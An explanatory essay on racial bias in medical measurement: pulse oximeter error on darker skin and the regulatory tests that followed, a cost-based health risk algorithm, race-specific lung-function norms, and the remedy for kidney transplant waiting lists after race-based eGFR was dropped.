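Physicians had evidence of the problem by 1990, when Jubran and Tobin's *Reliability of Pulse Oximetry in Titrating Supplemental Oxygen Therapy in Ventilator-Dependent Patients* compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in 54 patients on ventilators. The two differed by more than 4 percentage points in 27 percent of cases among Black patients and 11 percent among white patients. A target reading of 92 percent reliably indicated enough oxygen in white patients, but Black patients needed a target of 95 percent.

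Using those two targets would have amounted to a race correction. One advantage was that hospitals could have adopted it immediately with the oximeters they already owned. But the targets were based on data from 54 people and a few devices, and a single target for all Black patients would have given some of them more oxygen than they needed.

Laboratory work later linked the error to skin pigment. In 2005, Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus tested three oximeters on volunteers for *Effects of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximeter Accuracy at Low Saturation*. At true saturations between 60 and 70 percent, the readings were too high by an average of 3.6 percentage points in people with dark skin and 0.4 in people with light skin. Saturations that low are rare on an ordinary ward, so the finding was easy to set aside.

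Complaints were unlikely to reveal the error, because a nurse who sees a reading of 94 has no reason to report it and usually no reason to order the arterial test that would show it was wrong. The FDA summary analyzes 12,248 adverse event reports on oximeters from 2000 to October 2023, but its table of reports related to inaccurate readings covers only 101.

The pandemic brought the question back, because hospitals and households were suddenly relying on these devices to decide who needed care. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings in hospital records with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of them. It counted low oxygen as missed when the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent but arterial saturation was below 88 percent. At the University of Michigan, low oxygen was missed in 88 of the 749 readings of 92 to 96 percent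 from Black patients (11.7 percent) and 99 of the 2,778 from white patients (3.6 percent). In older data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0 and 6.2 percent.

A small average bias in the device can produce a roughly threefold difference in missed cases. A 2022 meta-analysis by Shi and colleagues, described in the FDA summary, found that oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 1.5 points in people described as Black (95 percent confidence interval 0.95 to 2.09). If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, a bias of that size raises the share of dangerous overestimates, those more than 5 points too high, from about 5 percent of readings to about 12 percent.

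The 2020 study has weaknesses. A patient's oxygen can change in ten minutes, so some of the disagreement between the two tests was not due to oximeter error, though this would normally affect both groups. Patients who get arterial tests are also sicker than most. The study also measured how often reassuring readings were false. If more of the Black patients in the sample were truly low on oxygen, more of their reassuring readings would be false even with an unbiased device. Comparing errors at the same arterial saturation avoids this problem, and the laboratory studies, which do this, also found a difference. The FDA reviewed 46 articles. In one of the earlier reviews it covers, 22 of 28 studies found that oximeters overestimated saturation in people with darker skin.

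Fawzy, Wu and colleagues connected the error to treatment in *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility Among Patients With COVID-19* (2022). At the time, a saturation of 94 percent or less made a patient eligible for certain drugs. The researchers modeled true saturation using patients with both kinds of measurement, then applied the model to patients who had only oximeter readings. It identified 1,903 patients whose oxygen had probably fallen to the threshold before the oximeter showed it. The oximeter never showed it for 451 of them, more than half of whom were Black. Among the rest, eligibility was recognized a median of one hour later for Black patients than for white patients. That delay may matter little to most patients, but never qualifying for a drug could matter a great deal. The counts are approximate because the true saturations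 were predicted.

### Measuring skin instead of recording race

These hospital studies used race because that is what medical records contain. But melanin absorbs the light, and people in the same racial category vary widely in how much they have. Race may also correlate with other things that affect a reading, such as poor circulation. In the meta-analysis by Shi and colleagues, studies that classified people by skin pigmentation found an average overestimate of 1.1 points at high levels of pigment, compared with 1.5 in studies that used race. The confidence intervals overlap, so we can't tell from this difference whether race reflects something besides pigmentation.

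Newer studies measure skin tone with an instrument. The largest is EXAKT, which Daniel Martin and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in January 2026. They tested five fingertip models that England's health service had sent to patients at home during the pandemic, comparing about 11,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial values from 903 adults in 24 intensive care units. All five models read higher on darker skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. The effect on missed cases varied much more. When the researchers treated readings above 94 percent as reassuring, the share of low-oxygen cases missed was about 5 percentage points higher for darker skin with one model and 35 points higher with another.

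That variation is a practical reason not to correct readings by race at the bedside. Subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's reading would overcorrect some devices and undercorrect others, and it would not help dark-skinned patients whom the hospital records as Asian. A review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, also described by the FDA, found that the error could vary substantially between patients regardless of race, and a correction for the group average would not remove that variation.

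The device itself could make a better adjustment. The FDA summary lists several options:

- showing a reading only when the pulse signal is strong enough;
- using a laser or another light source with a narrower band;
- adding more wavelengths, so that the software can estimate melanin and compensate for it;
- measuring the patient's skin color and choosing a calibration curve to match.

The last two would make the output depend on pigmentation, so they are close to group adjustments. Unlike a race correction, though, they use a measurement of what causes the error, and nobody has to decide a patient's race. Someone who opposes race in the kidney equation could consistently accept them. They would still need to be checked against arterial blood, because measuring skin color badly could introduce a new error.

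Oximeter error can also affect how doctors score the severity of sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during the night. One standard method counts only the breathing events in which the oximeter reading drops by at least 4 points. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study of two large US cohorts by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham. They identified breathing events from airflow, without using oxygen readings, then checked how many met the 4-point rule. The proportion that did was 21 percent lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20 percent lower in the other.

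An error that grows as oxygen falls would cause this, but a constant error would not, because it would cancel when one reading is subtracted from another. If an oximeter reads 1 point too high at a saturation of 95 and 2 points too high at 91, a true drop of 4 points appears as a drop of 3, from 96 to 93, and the event doesn't count.

Azarbarzin and colleagues had no arterial samples, so they could not show directly that the oximeters were wrong. Black participants might really have had smaller drops in oxygen for the same disturbance in breathing. Two findings make it less likely that this fully explains the racial difference in oxygen-based scores. Scores based on the heart-rate response to each event showed no comparable racial difference. The heart-rate score was also associated with later cardiovascular disease or death among Black participants in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based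 scores were not significantly associated with either. Azarbarzin argues for making the measurement accurate for everyone rather than lowering the threshold for Black patients.

### What manufacturers have to show

The FDA's 2013 guidance asked manufacturers to include people with dark skin in tests of new oximeters. It recommended testing at least ten healthy volunteers. Two of them, or 15 percent if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented". According to the FDA summary, the agency based that share on census figures for race, not on the distribution of skin tones. Manufacturers used different scales to decide who counted as darkly pigmented.

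A device could follow this advice and still have a large differential bias, because the main test pooled everyone's readings. The test uses the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the reading and the arterial value. For a finger clip, it had to be under 3 points. Suppose eight light-skinned volunteers have an average error of zero, two dark-skinned volunteers have an average error of +4, and readings in both groups scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2. The mean square error is 4 in the first group and 20 in the second. Weighted by the number of people, the overall mean is 7.2 and its square root is 2.7, so the device passes despite a 4-point gap in average error between the groups.

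Public documents made such gaps hard to spot. A research letter described in the magazine Undark examined how often manufacturers discussed testing across skin tones. It found a modest increase after 2013, but most testing and calibration still appeared to involve people with light skin.

The FDA warned patients and clinicians about the limits of oximeters in February 2021, two months after the Michigan study. In January 2025 it proposed new tests in a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*.

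| | 2013 guidance | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| Pairs of readings and blood samples | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Mix of skin tones | At least 2 people or 15% with dark skin | At least 25% in each of three groups |
| How to assess skin | No single scale | Monk scale and skin-color angle |
| Overall error, finger clip | Under 3 points | Under 3 points |
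| Largest gap in average error between groups | No limit | Under 3.5 points at saturations of 70–85%, under 1.5 above 85% |

The Monk scale is a chart of ten skin tones, numbered from lightest to darkest, that an observer compares with the volunteer's forehead. The draft groups them as 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Since two observers can disagree, the FDA also wants an instrument reading, the individual typology angle:

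$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

L* is the skin's lightness from 0 to 100, and b* is how yellow it is. Darker skin gives a lower angle. The chart's color for tone 6 has an angle of about 11 degrees, and its color for tone 8 has one of about −55. At least half of the darkest group must be at −50 or below, so a manufacturer can't fill it with people near the boundary. The limits on the gap also apply across a 100-degree difference in the angle, with the angle measured where the sensor's light enters the skin. A manufacturer must show statistically that the true gap is within the limit, so a small, noisy study would probably fail.

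The manufacturer of a device that passes could state on the packaging that it performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA would add the device to a public list. For oximeters already on the market, the FDA recommends that manufacturers collect the same kind of evidence and plans to review most submissions of it within 30 days. The recommendations are not binding.

Critics object that the draft leaves out most oximeters sold directly to consumers, which are officially "wellness" or sports products that the FDA doesn't review. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School told Undark that people may use them to decide whether to seek care, unaware that the devices may not work well on their skin. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had a different objection. McCarty (2025), in *ISO, IEC advise against simplistic approaches to pulse ox performance*, reports that they urged the agency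 to look beyond pigmentation.

The tests use healthy volunteers with warm hands and a strong pulse, but many hospital patients have poor circulation, the condition in which the San Francisco study found the racial differences. The FDA has supported hospital studies in adults and children that record both skin color and blood flow. The permitted gap is also debatable. Above a saturation of 85, the draft would accept any gap under 1.5 points, and Shi and colleagues found an average overestimate of 1.5 points in Black patients.

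The FDA has been slow to finalize the draft. Van Alstin's *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters* reported that a final version was expected in 2025. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* left it off both of the agency's priority lists and described it as under construction. It was still unfinished in October 2026, when Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reported that completing it had become a second-tier priority for the following twelve months. There is no sign that the FDA had issued a final version by early December.

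The international standard changed first. The third edition of ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*, published in April 2026, requires more volunteers, with a wider range of skin tones, and a smaller overall error than the 2017 edition did. It also requires manufacturers to determine differential bias, which was previously optional.

Manufacturers have begun to advertise new devices on these terms. Medtronic announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its Nell-EQ system, and said its studies included people across the full range of skin tones. Including people with dark skin is necessary, but it doesn't show that the error was the same for them. In July, Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reported a root mean square error of 1.6 points across diverse skin tones. That is well under the limit of 3, but it is an overall figure.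 If a third of the volunteers had readings 1.8 points too high on average, the others had no bias, and individual readings scattered by 1.2 points, the overall error would also be 1.6. The 1.8-point gap between the groups would exceed the draft's limit for saturations above 85 percent. To rule this out, a buyer needs the average error for each skin-tone group.

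## Health records and outcomes: a cost-based risk score and lung-function norms

The kidney researchers could check an estimate against a tracked marker, and the oximeter researchers could check a reading against arterial blood. Other tools estimate things nobody can measure directly, such as how much extra care a patient will need next year, or how much air a patient's lungs would move if they were healthy. Auditors of these tools have to rely on medical records and on what later happens to patients, and their findings depend on which record or outcome they choose to trust.

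### A score that predicted spending

Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied the cost-based score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Health systems use this software, one of the largest commercial products of its kind, to choose patients with complicated illnesses for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict what their care would cost the following year. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

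Independent researchers rarely get to examine how a commercial product works, but this team had the software's inputs, its scores and the quantity it was predicting, along with later records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They compared Black and white patients with the same score, who should have been about equally ill if the score reflected need equally well in both groups. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. That count depends on doctors' diagnoses, so laboratory results and blood pressure readings are a useful second check. By those measures, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

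The score looked fair when the researchers compared it with actual costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who tested only how accurately the software predicted costs would have passed it.

Cost was a misleading proxy for need because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, even though everyone in the study was insured. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The paper suggests several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases, but its data could not separate them. Because the algorithm's inputs included the previous year's procedures and costs, a patient who had received little care could appear to need little.

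### Changing what the score predicts

To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a different selection. They took the white patient just above the 97th percentile and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next two patients were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

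Those figures are shares of the people selected, not of all Black patients. The higher one came from a simulation that used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a real score would have to predict.

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, again without race. The models differed only in what they learned to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

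| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, but it made the model worse at finding expensive patients. The paper accepts that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for a health system that runs the program partly to save money. But these programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model that predicted avoidable costs was the best at finding those savings, so even a manager who cared only about the budget had a reason to change the target. That model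 also selected more Black patients than the one that predicted total cost.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the software's inputs and training method but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

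An imperfect score would probably leave some gap whatever it predicted, because members of a sicker group tend to be sicker than their scores suggest. Black patients at the hospital averaged 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients. But changing only the target shrank the gap by 84 percent, so most of the gap must have come from the target.

The software already had diagnoses among its inputs, whereas the refitted kidney equation used only creatinine, age and sex. A model with a better target could make better use of those diagnoses.

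Doctors did little to offset the bias. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, while choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9 percent. Doctors may have had good reasons for some choices, but the records don't show them. The audit also did not measure who would benefit from extra help. Like the health system, it relied on the assumption that the sickest patients would. A count of conditions is itself a proxy for sickness, and it treats a mild illness like a severe one.

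### Two norms for the same breath

In spirometry, the most common lung test, a patient breathes in as deeply as possible, then blows the air out as hard and fast as they can. The machine records the total volume exhaled, called forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume exhaled in the first second, called FEV1. If the ratio of FEV1 to FVC is low, the airways are probably narrowed, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A low FVC with a normal ratio may mean the lungs can't expand fully, and doctors usually order further tests.

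The machine measures liters of air, and nobody in this dispute claims that it measures them worse in Black patients. The disagreement is over what to compare them with. Tall people have larger lungs than short people, and lung function declines with age, so laboratories use a reference equation to predict what a healthy person of the patient's age, sex and height would blow. They report the result as a percentage of that prediction:

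$$\text{percent predicted} = 100 \times \frac{\text{measured volume}}{\text{predicted volume}}$$

Lung-function norms include a lower limit of normal, usually the value that 95 percent of comparable healthy people exceed. By this definition, one healthy person in twenty has an abnormal result.

For decades the standard equations also depended on race. *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 40-year-old man who is 6 feet tall and has an FEV1 of 3.50 liters.

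| Reference equation | Predicted FEV1 | Lower limit of normal | Percent predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 3.84 liters | 2.95 liters | 91% | Normal |
| White | 4.50 liters | 3.56 liters | 78% | Abnormal |

Lower lung-function norms for Black people have a long history. In the 19th century, the plantation physician Samuel Cartwright measured lungs to support claims of Black inferiority. Some later adjustments were meant to protect Black people. In 1978, US workplace regulators proposed a 15 percent adjustment for Black cotton workers so that lung tests would not lead employers to discriminate against them.

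The modern norms came from people who didn't smoke and had no known lung disease. Black participants in this group had lower average lung volumes than white participants of the same age, sex and height. One explanation is that people of the same height can differ in leg length and chest size. Another is that premature birth, childhood infections and polluted air had reduced the lung function of people who still counted as healthy. A systematic review cited by Bhakta and colleagues found that social and economic factors explained from 2 to 43 percent of the difference in FEV1.

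If body proportions explain the gap in lung function, a single norm will classify some healthy Black people as ill. But if the gap comes from early harm, a race-specific norm will count the effects of that harm as normal. Testing more healthy volunteers in the same way can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same averages.

### Averaging the old equations

In 2012 an international network, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), published separate equations for four groups, using data from 57,395 white, 8,255 Southeast Asian, 4,992 Northeast Asian and 3,545 African American participants. A newer equation, GLI Global, combines the same data and takes only age, sex and height as inputs. Its developers weighted the groups to count about equally, because white participants made up 77 percent of the data and a simple pooled equation would have been close to the white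 norm.

The resulting norm lies between the old Black and white ones. In *ATS Statement on the Use of Race and Ethnicity*, the pediatric lung specialist Stephanie Lovinsky-Desir gives the example of a 54-year-old man with an FVC of 3.90 liters. This is 81 percent of the prediction under the Black equation, 68 percent under the white one, and 74 percent under an earlier average equation whose predictions are nearly identical to GLI Global's. Boas, Tan and Ren (2025) point out in *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* that "race neutral" describes how a laboratory uses GLI Global, not how its developers made it. Different weights would have moved the line between normal and abnormal for everyone.

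The American Thoracic Society (ATS), the main US professional society for lung medicine, held a workshop on the question in 2021 that ended without agreement. After further studies, most participants supported a change. In a 2023 statement by Bhakta and colleagues, the society advised laboratories to replace race-specific equations with an average one, GLI Global. It placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep using race. It also warned that the effects of the change were uncertain and that doctors should not diagnose disease solely from a result near the lower limit.

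Hospitals have adopted race-neutral lung-function norms unevenly. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments* reports that its own hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco have switched. Six of the eight facilities in one regional network of veterans' hospitals had switched when *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now* appeared.

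### Checking the norms against outcomes

A useful norm should help identify people who have or will develop lung disease, so researchers compared the equations on symptoms, scans and survival. Four studies cited by Bhakta and colleagues found that Black and white people with the same percent predicted had more similar death rates when the same equation was used for both groups. Supporters of the change took this as evidence that the race-specific equations had made Black patients' lungs look healthier than they were.

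But Bhakta and colleagues note that lung disease explains little of the difference in mortality between Black and white Americans. If Black people die earlier for other reasons, any equation that lowers their lung results relative to white people's will match survival better, whether or not their lungs are diseased.

*Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* (Non, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether including race in lung-function equations helps identify people with breathlessness, or with emphysema, trapped air or thickened airway walls on a CT scan. The researchers built new equations with and without race from healthy people who had never smoked, then applied these and the existing equations to current and former smokers in a large COPD study. The race-specific equations had no advantage. Equations without race fitted the breathlessness data slightly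 better, although the researchers could not say whether the improvement mattered clinically. On average, the equations without race moved 19 percent of the Black participants into a worse severity class, mostly at the mild end.

The largest comparison, which James Diao and his coauthors published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, covered 369,077 people from five datasets. They used the C statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has an outcome, such as a hospital stay, has a worse lung result than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across symptoms, hospital stays, new disease and deaths, switching equations changed the C statistic by between −0.008 and +0.011.

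That near-tie weakens the case for race-specific norms, since a more complicated equation should do something better. It is also weak evidence that the new norm is right, because the C statistic depends only on how patients rank. For Black men of the same age and height, switching norms changes the number that all their results are divided by, which leaves their order unchanged. The switch can therefore reclassify many of them without affecting how well the test ranks them.

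Diao's team also tested the equations at the lower limit of normal, where switching equations did make a difference. For most outcomes, the race-neutral equation flagged more of the Black participants who had the outcome and more of those who did not. Among white and Hispanic participants, both numbers fell. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

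Another approach is to follow the people whose labels change. Darshali Vyas, who led the 2020 survey of race corrections, did this at Massachusetts General Hospital with Zhao and colleagues in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025). They found 110 Black patients whose FEV1 was normal under the old race-specific equation but abnormal under the new race-neutral one. These patients' FEV1 fell by 2.06 percent a year, compared with 1.59 percent in Black patients whose results were normal under both equations and 1.89 percent in those whose results were abnormal under both.

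The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the new labels are probably accurate. The differences were not statistically significant, and the plausible range for the reclassified patients was 0.64 to 3.47 percent a year. For FVC, the reclassified Black patients declined at about the same rate as those who stayed normal. Vyas and colleagues suggest that deaths among the sickest patients may have distorted the FVC results. The design is good, but it needs many more Black patients.

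### Counting the people who cross a line

Reclassification studies estimate how many people would get a different label. Diao's team applied the race-specific equations and GLI Global to a national health survey and scaled the results up to the US population. The table shows the projected net changes after a switch to GLI Global.

| | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low FEV1 or FVC with a normal ratio | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
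| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Lung results that rule out firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Moderate to severe impairment rating at work | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Annual disability payments to veterans | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

These are projections, and some count people whom the change would never affect, such as those in the firefighting row who have no plans to fight fires. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

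Diao's team also recalculated the 2020 US lung transplant waiting list, which still used spirometry to help set priority. Black and Asian candidates would have moved up 21 places on average, but this would have shortened their expected wait by only about four days. One Black woman would have moved up 150 places and waited almost five weeks less. The current allocation score does not use spirometry.

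In a newer study, *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, Russell, Han and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed tests of 7,877 patients at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, 89 percent of them Black, to see how the switch would change the results. Among Black patients, 14.7 percent of FEV1 results moved from normal to abnormal and none moved the other way. Among white patients, 10.0 percent moved from abnormal to normal. The direction was expected, because the new equation predicts higher volumes for Black patients than the old one did. The study adds a measure of how many patients had results close enough to the cutoff to cross it.

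The Grady study also shows that the effect of changing equations depends heavily on which ones a laboratory used before. The share of Black patients with an abnormal total lung capacity, a separate measurement, rose from 6.7 to 40.8 percent. The hospital had been applying a 12 percent race correction to this measurement, and its old norm for men came from a 1964 study group that included many smokers. The recommended replacement has no race term, but it is based entirely on white people, so using it for everyone makes their lung capacity the standard.

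Russell and colleagues caution that their figures do not necessarily mean better detection of disease. Boas and colleagues go further than such data allow. They describe two large studies that recalculated the lung-function results of children and of people with cystic fibrosis, and conclude that doctors have probably underestimated lung disease in Black patients and other minorities. Like the Brigham recalculation of kidney results, these studies only compare one equation with another, so they cannot establish that conclusion, though it may be true.

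### Jobs, surgery and disability pay

An abnormal result can bring treatment or disability pay, but it can also make someone lose a job, affordable insurance or the chance of an operation. Critics of the new norms argue that Black patients will bear most of these losses. Bhakta and colleagues list firefighting, commercial diving, military service and work around coal or cotton dust among the jobs at risk. Surgeons also use FEV1 to judge whether a patient can survive having part of a lung removed to treat cancer. In one study that Diao's team cites, surgeons were less likely to recommend this operation for Black patients when they interpreted the results with race-neutral equations. The operation might have cured some of those patients and caused serious complications in others.

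Non and colleagues reply that failing to diagnose lung disease is the greater danger, because Black patients already have high rates of it and receive worse care. They also argue that a dangerous job could make a worker with damaged lungs sicker. This second argument assumes that a lower test result means the same risk for a Black worker as for a white one. Bhakta and colleagues say nobody has the data to show whether that is true.

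They propose changing how employers, insurers and surgeons use the number. Someone near a cutoff could have further tests, such as those surgeons already order for borderline patients. An employer could hire the person and provide protection and regular monitoring. Laboratories could also test workers before exposure to dust or fumes, so doctors can compare later results with each worker's own baseline instead of a group norm.

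Such changes would not compensate people for earlier decisions. In a 2025 article described by Mass General Brigham, Rohan Khazanchi and three coauthors call for an end to race-based ratings of work-related lung damage. They also want a remedy for patients whose disability or workers' compensation payments may have been too low because a race-based equation understated their impairment.

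## What happened after race corrections were removed

Kidney transplantation offers more direct evidence than reclassification studies, which can only project what a new formula will do. The US transplant system barred the race correction and then credited Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of it, so researchers could count the transplants that followed.

### Two rules for the waiting list

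The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for sharing donated organs. Its kidney policy used to let each hospital choose an equation with or without race. On June 27, 2022, the OPTN board voted to bar race-based equations from July 27 (OPTN, 2022). Hospitals could then use any equation without a race variable, including the 2021 equation.

The ban did not help Black candidates whose waiting time had already started late. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022) sets out the remedy. The board approved it on December 5, 2022, and it took effect on January 5, 2023. Hospitals had until January 3, 2024 to search the old medical records of everyone on their kidney lists, apply for credit for those who qualified, and attest that they had finished. The draft OPTN released for comment had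 only encouraged hospitals to take part.

Some later accounts misdate these steps. For example, Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* dates the lookback's announcement to December 2023, but by then hospitals had only weeks left to complete it.

To qualify, a candidate had to be registered as Black and have a recorded eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term. The hospital could send a laboratory report showing both values, or recalculate the result. OPTN then moved the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that test.

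This can be more generous than applying the 2021 equation to old tests. For the 55-year-old man in the earlier example, the old equation's non-Black value reaches 20 at a creatinine of about 3.3, while the 2021 equation reaches it at about 3.5. The non-Black value comes from deleting the old equation's race term, which was the option with the largest error for Black patients in the validation data. But hospitals had used the same calculation for everyone else on the list, so the credit puts him where a non-Black man with the same blood test would have been. Williams thinks the list should treat people with the same measured GFR alike, and someone who holds that view could object to the credit.

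*6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023) reports 6,103 completed waiting time modifications by July 2023, but only 12 of 232 kidney programs had attested that they were finished. *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) reports that by the deadline all 230 active programs had attested and the total had reached 14,701. The median credit was 1.7 years of waiting time.

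### Transplants before and after

A simple comparison of the years before and after the July 2022 ban looks encouraging. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) shows that the share of kidney transplants going to Black patients rose from 28.4 to 30.2 percent. The share of new Black registrations that qualified for waiting time through dialysis fell from 63 to 52 percent, which suggests that more people qualified on a blood test before their kidneys failed.

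| | Transplant from a deceased donor within a year of listing: before | After | Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | 5.14 | 4.27 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | 6.35 | 5.17 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | 5.81 | 4.14 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | 5.01 | 4.47 |

The chance of getting a transplant within a year rose as much for Asian candidates, whom the race term had never affected, as for Black candidates. Deaths fell in every group. Something besides the equation was clearly changing, and the period after the ban also includes the lookback, so these figures can't isolate the effect of either rule.

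Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues tried to isolate the lookback in a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives the main results. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before a policy and checks whether the outcome departs from it afterward. The standard form is:

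$$\text{rate}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 A_t + \beta_3 A_t (t - t_0)$$

Here t is the month, t₀ is the month the policy starts, and A is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₂ measures the jump when the policy starts, and β₃ measures any change in the slope. Fitting the model separately to people the policy doesn't cover helps rule out causes that affect everyone, such as a rise in donated kidneys.

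The study covered 181,314 candidates, 56,344 of them Black, from January 2022 to June 2025. Waiting times were changed for 21,119 candidates, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The transplant rate among Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate among all other candidates did not change significantly (confidence interval -1.8 to 0.7). Afterward the rate fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month in both groups, so the decline is not good evidence that the benefit to Black candidates wore off.

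The comparison group makes it unlikely that a national increase in transplants explains the jump, but it can't rule out something else that affected mainly Black candidates at about the same time. For example, the ban on race-based equations had started only six months earlier and may still have been changing who joined the list.

The credits also arrived more gradually than the single step in the model implies. Howell's monthly figures show that OPTN processed 145 changes in January and February 2023 combined, and more than 1,000 a month only from April, so credits could not have caused much of a jump in January. A single-step model represents a gradual rise as a jump on whatever date the researchers choose, so the 5.3 is better read as a rough average difference than as an overnight effect.

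*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result by another method. It followed 166,099 adults over the 14 months before and after the lookback began, adjusting for diagnosis, insurance, time on dialysis and other characteristics. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose for Black candidates but not for similar non-Black candidates. Deaths on the list declined, with no apparent difference between the groups. The agreement is reassuring, but both teams used the same national records and included people who had worked on the policy. Martha Pavlakis, senior author on the Khazanchi study, chaired OPTN's kidney committee during the rollout, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

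The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) quotes a commentary by L. Ebony Boulware, who takes the findings to suggest that Black candidates' gain did not come at other patients' expense. But waiting time sets the order of the queue, so moving one candidate up moves another down. If every additional kidney for a Black candidate had come from another candidate, the other candidates, a group 2.2 times as large, would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. That loss is just outside the study's interval, but half of it would be well inside. The data are therefore evidence against full displacement but do not rule out partial displacement.

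A credit also does not guarantee a kidney. During the study, 7,484 of the credited candidates received a kidney, and some of them would have received one without the credit.

### Candidates who got no credit

Most Black candidates received no extra waiting time. Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found that hospitals had modified 32 percent of Black candidates' listings in the first year (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*). The share varied between transplant centers.

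Hospitals did not necessarily miss the other 68 percent. The race term delayed only patients whose creatinine spent time in a particular range, roughly 3.3 to 3.7 for the 55-year-old man. Someone whose kidneys failed quickly might have passed through that range in weeks. Others were never tested while in it because they learned of their disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. Some were tested, but at a clinic whose records the transplant center could not find.

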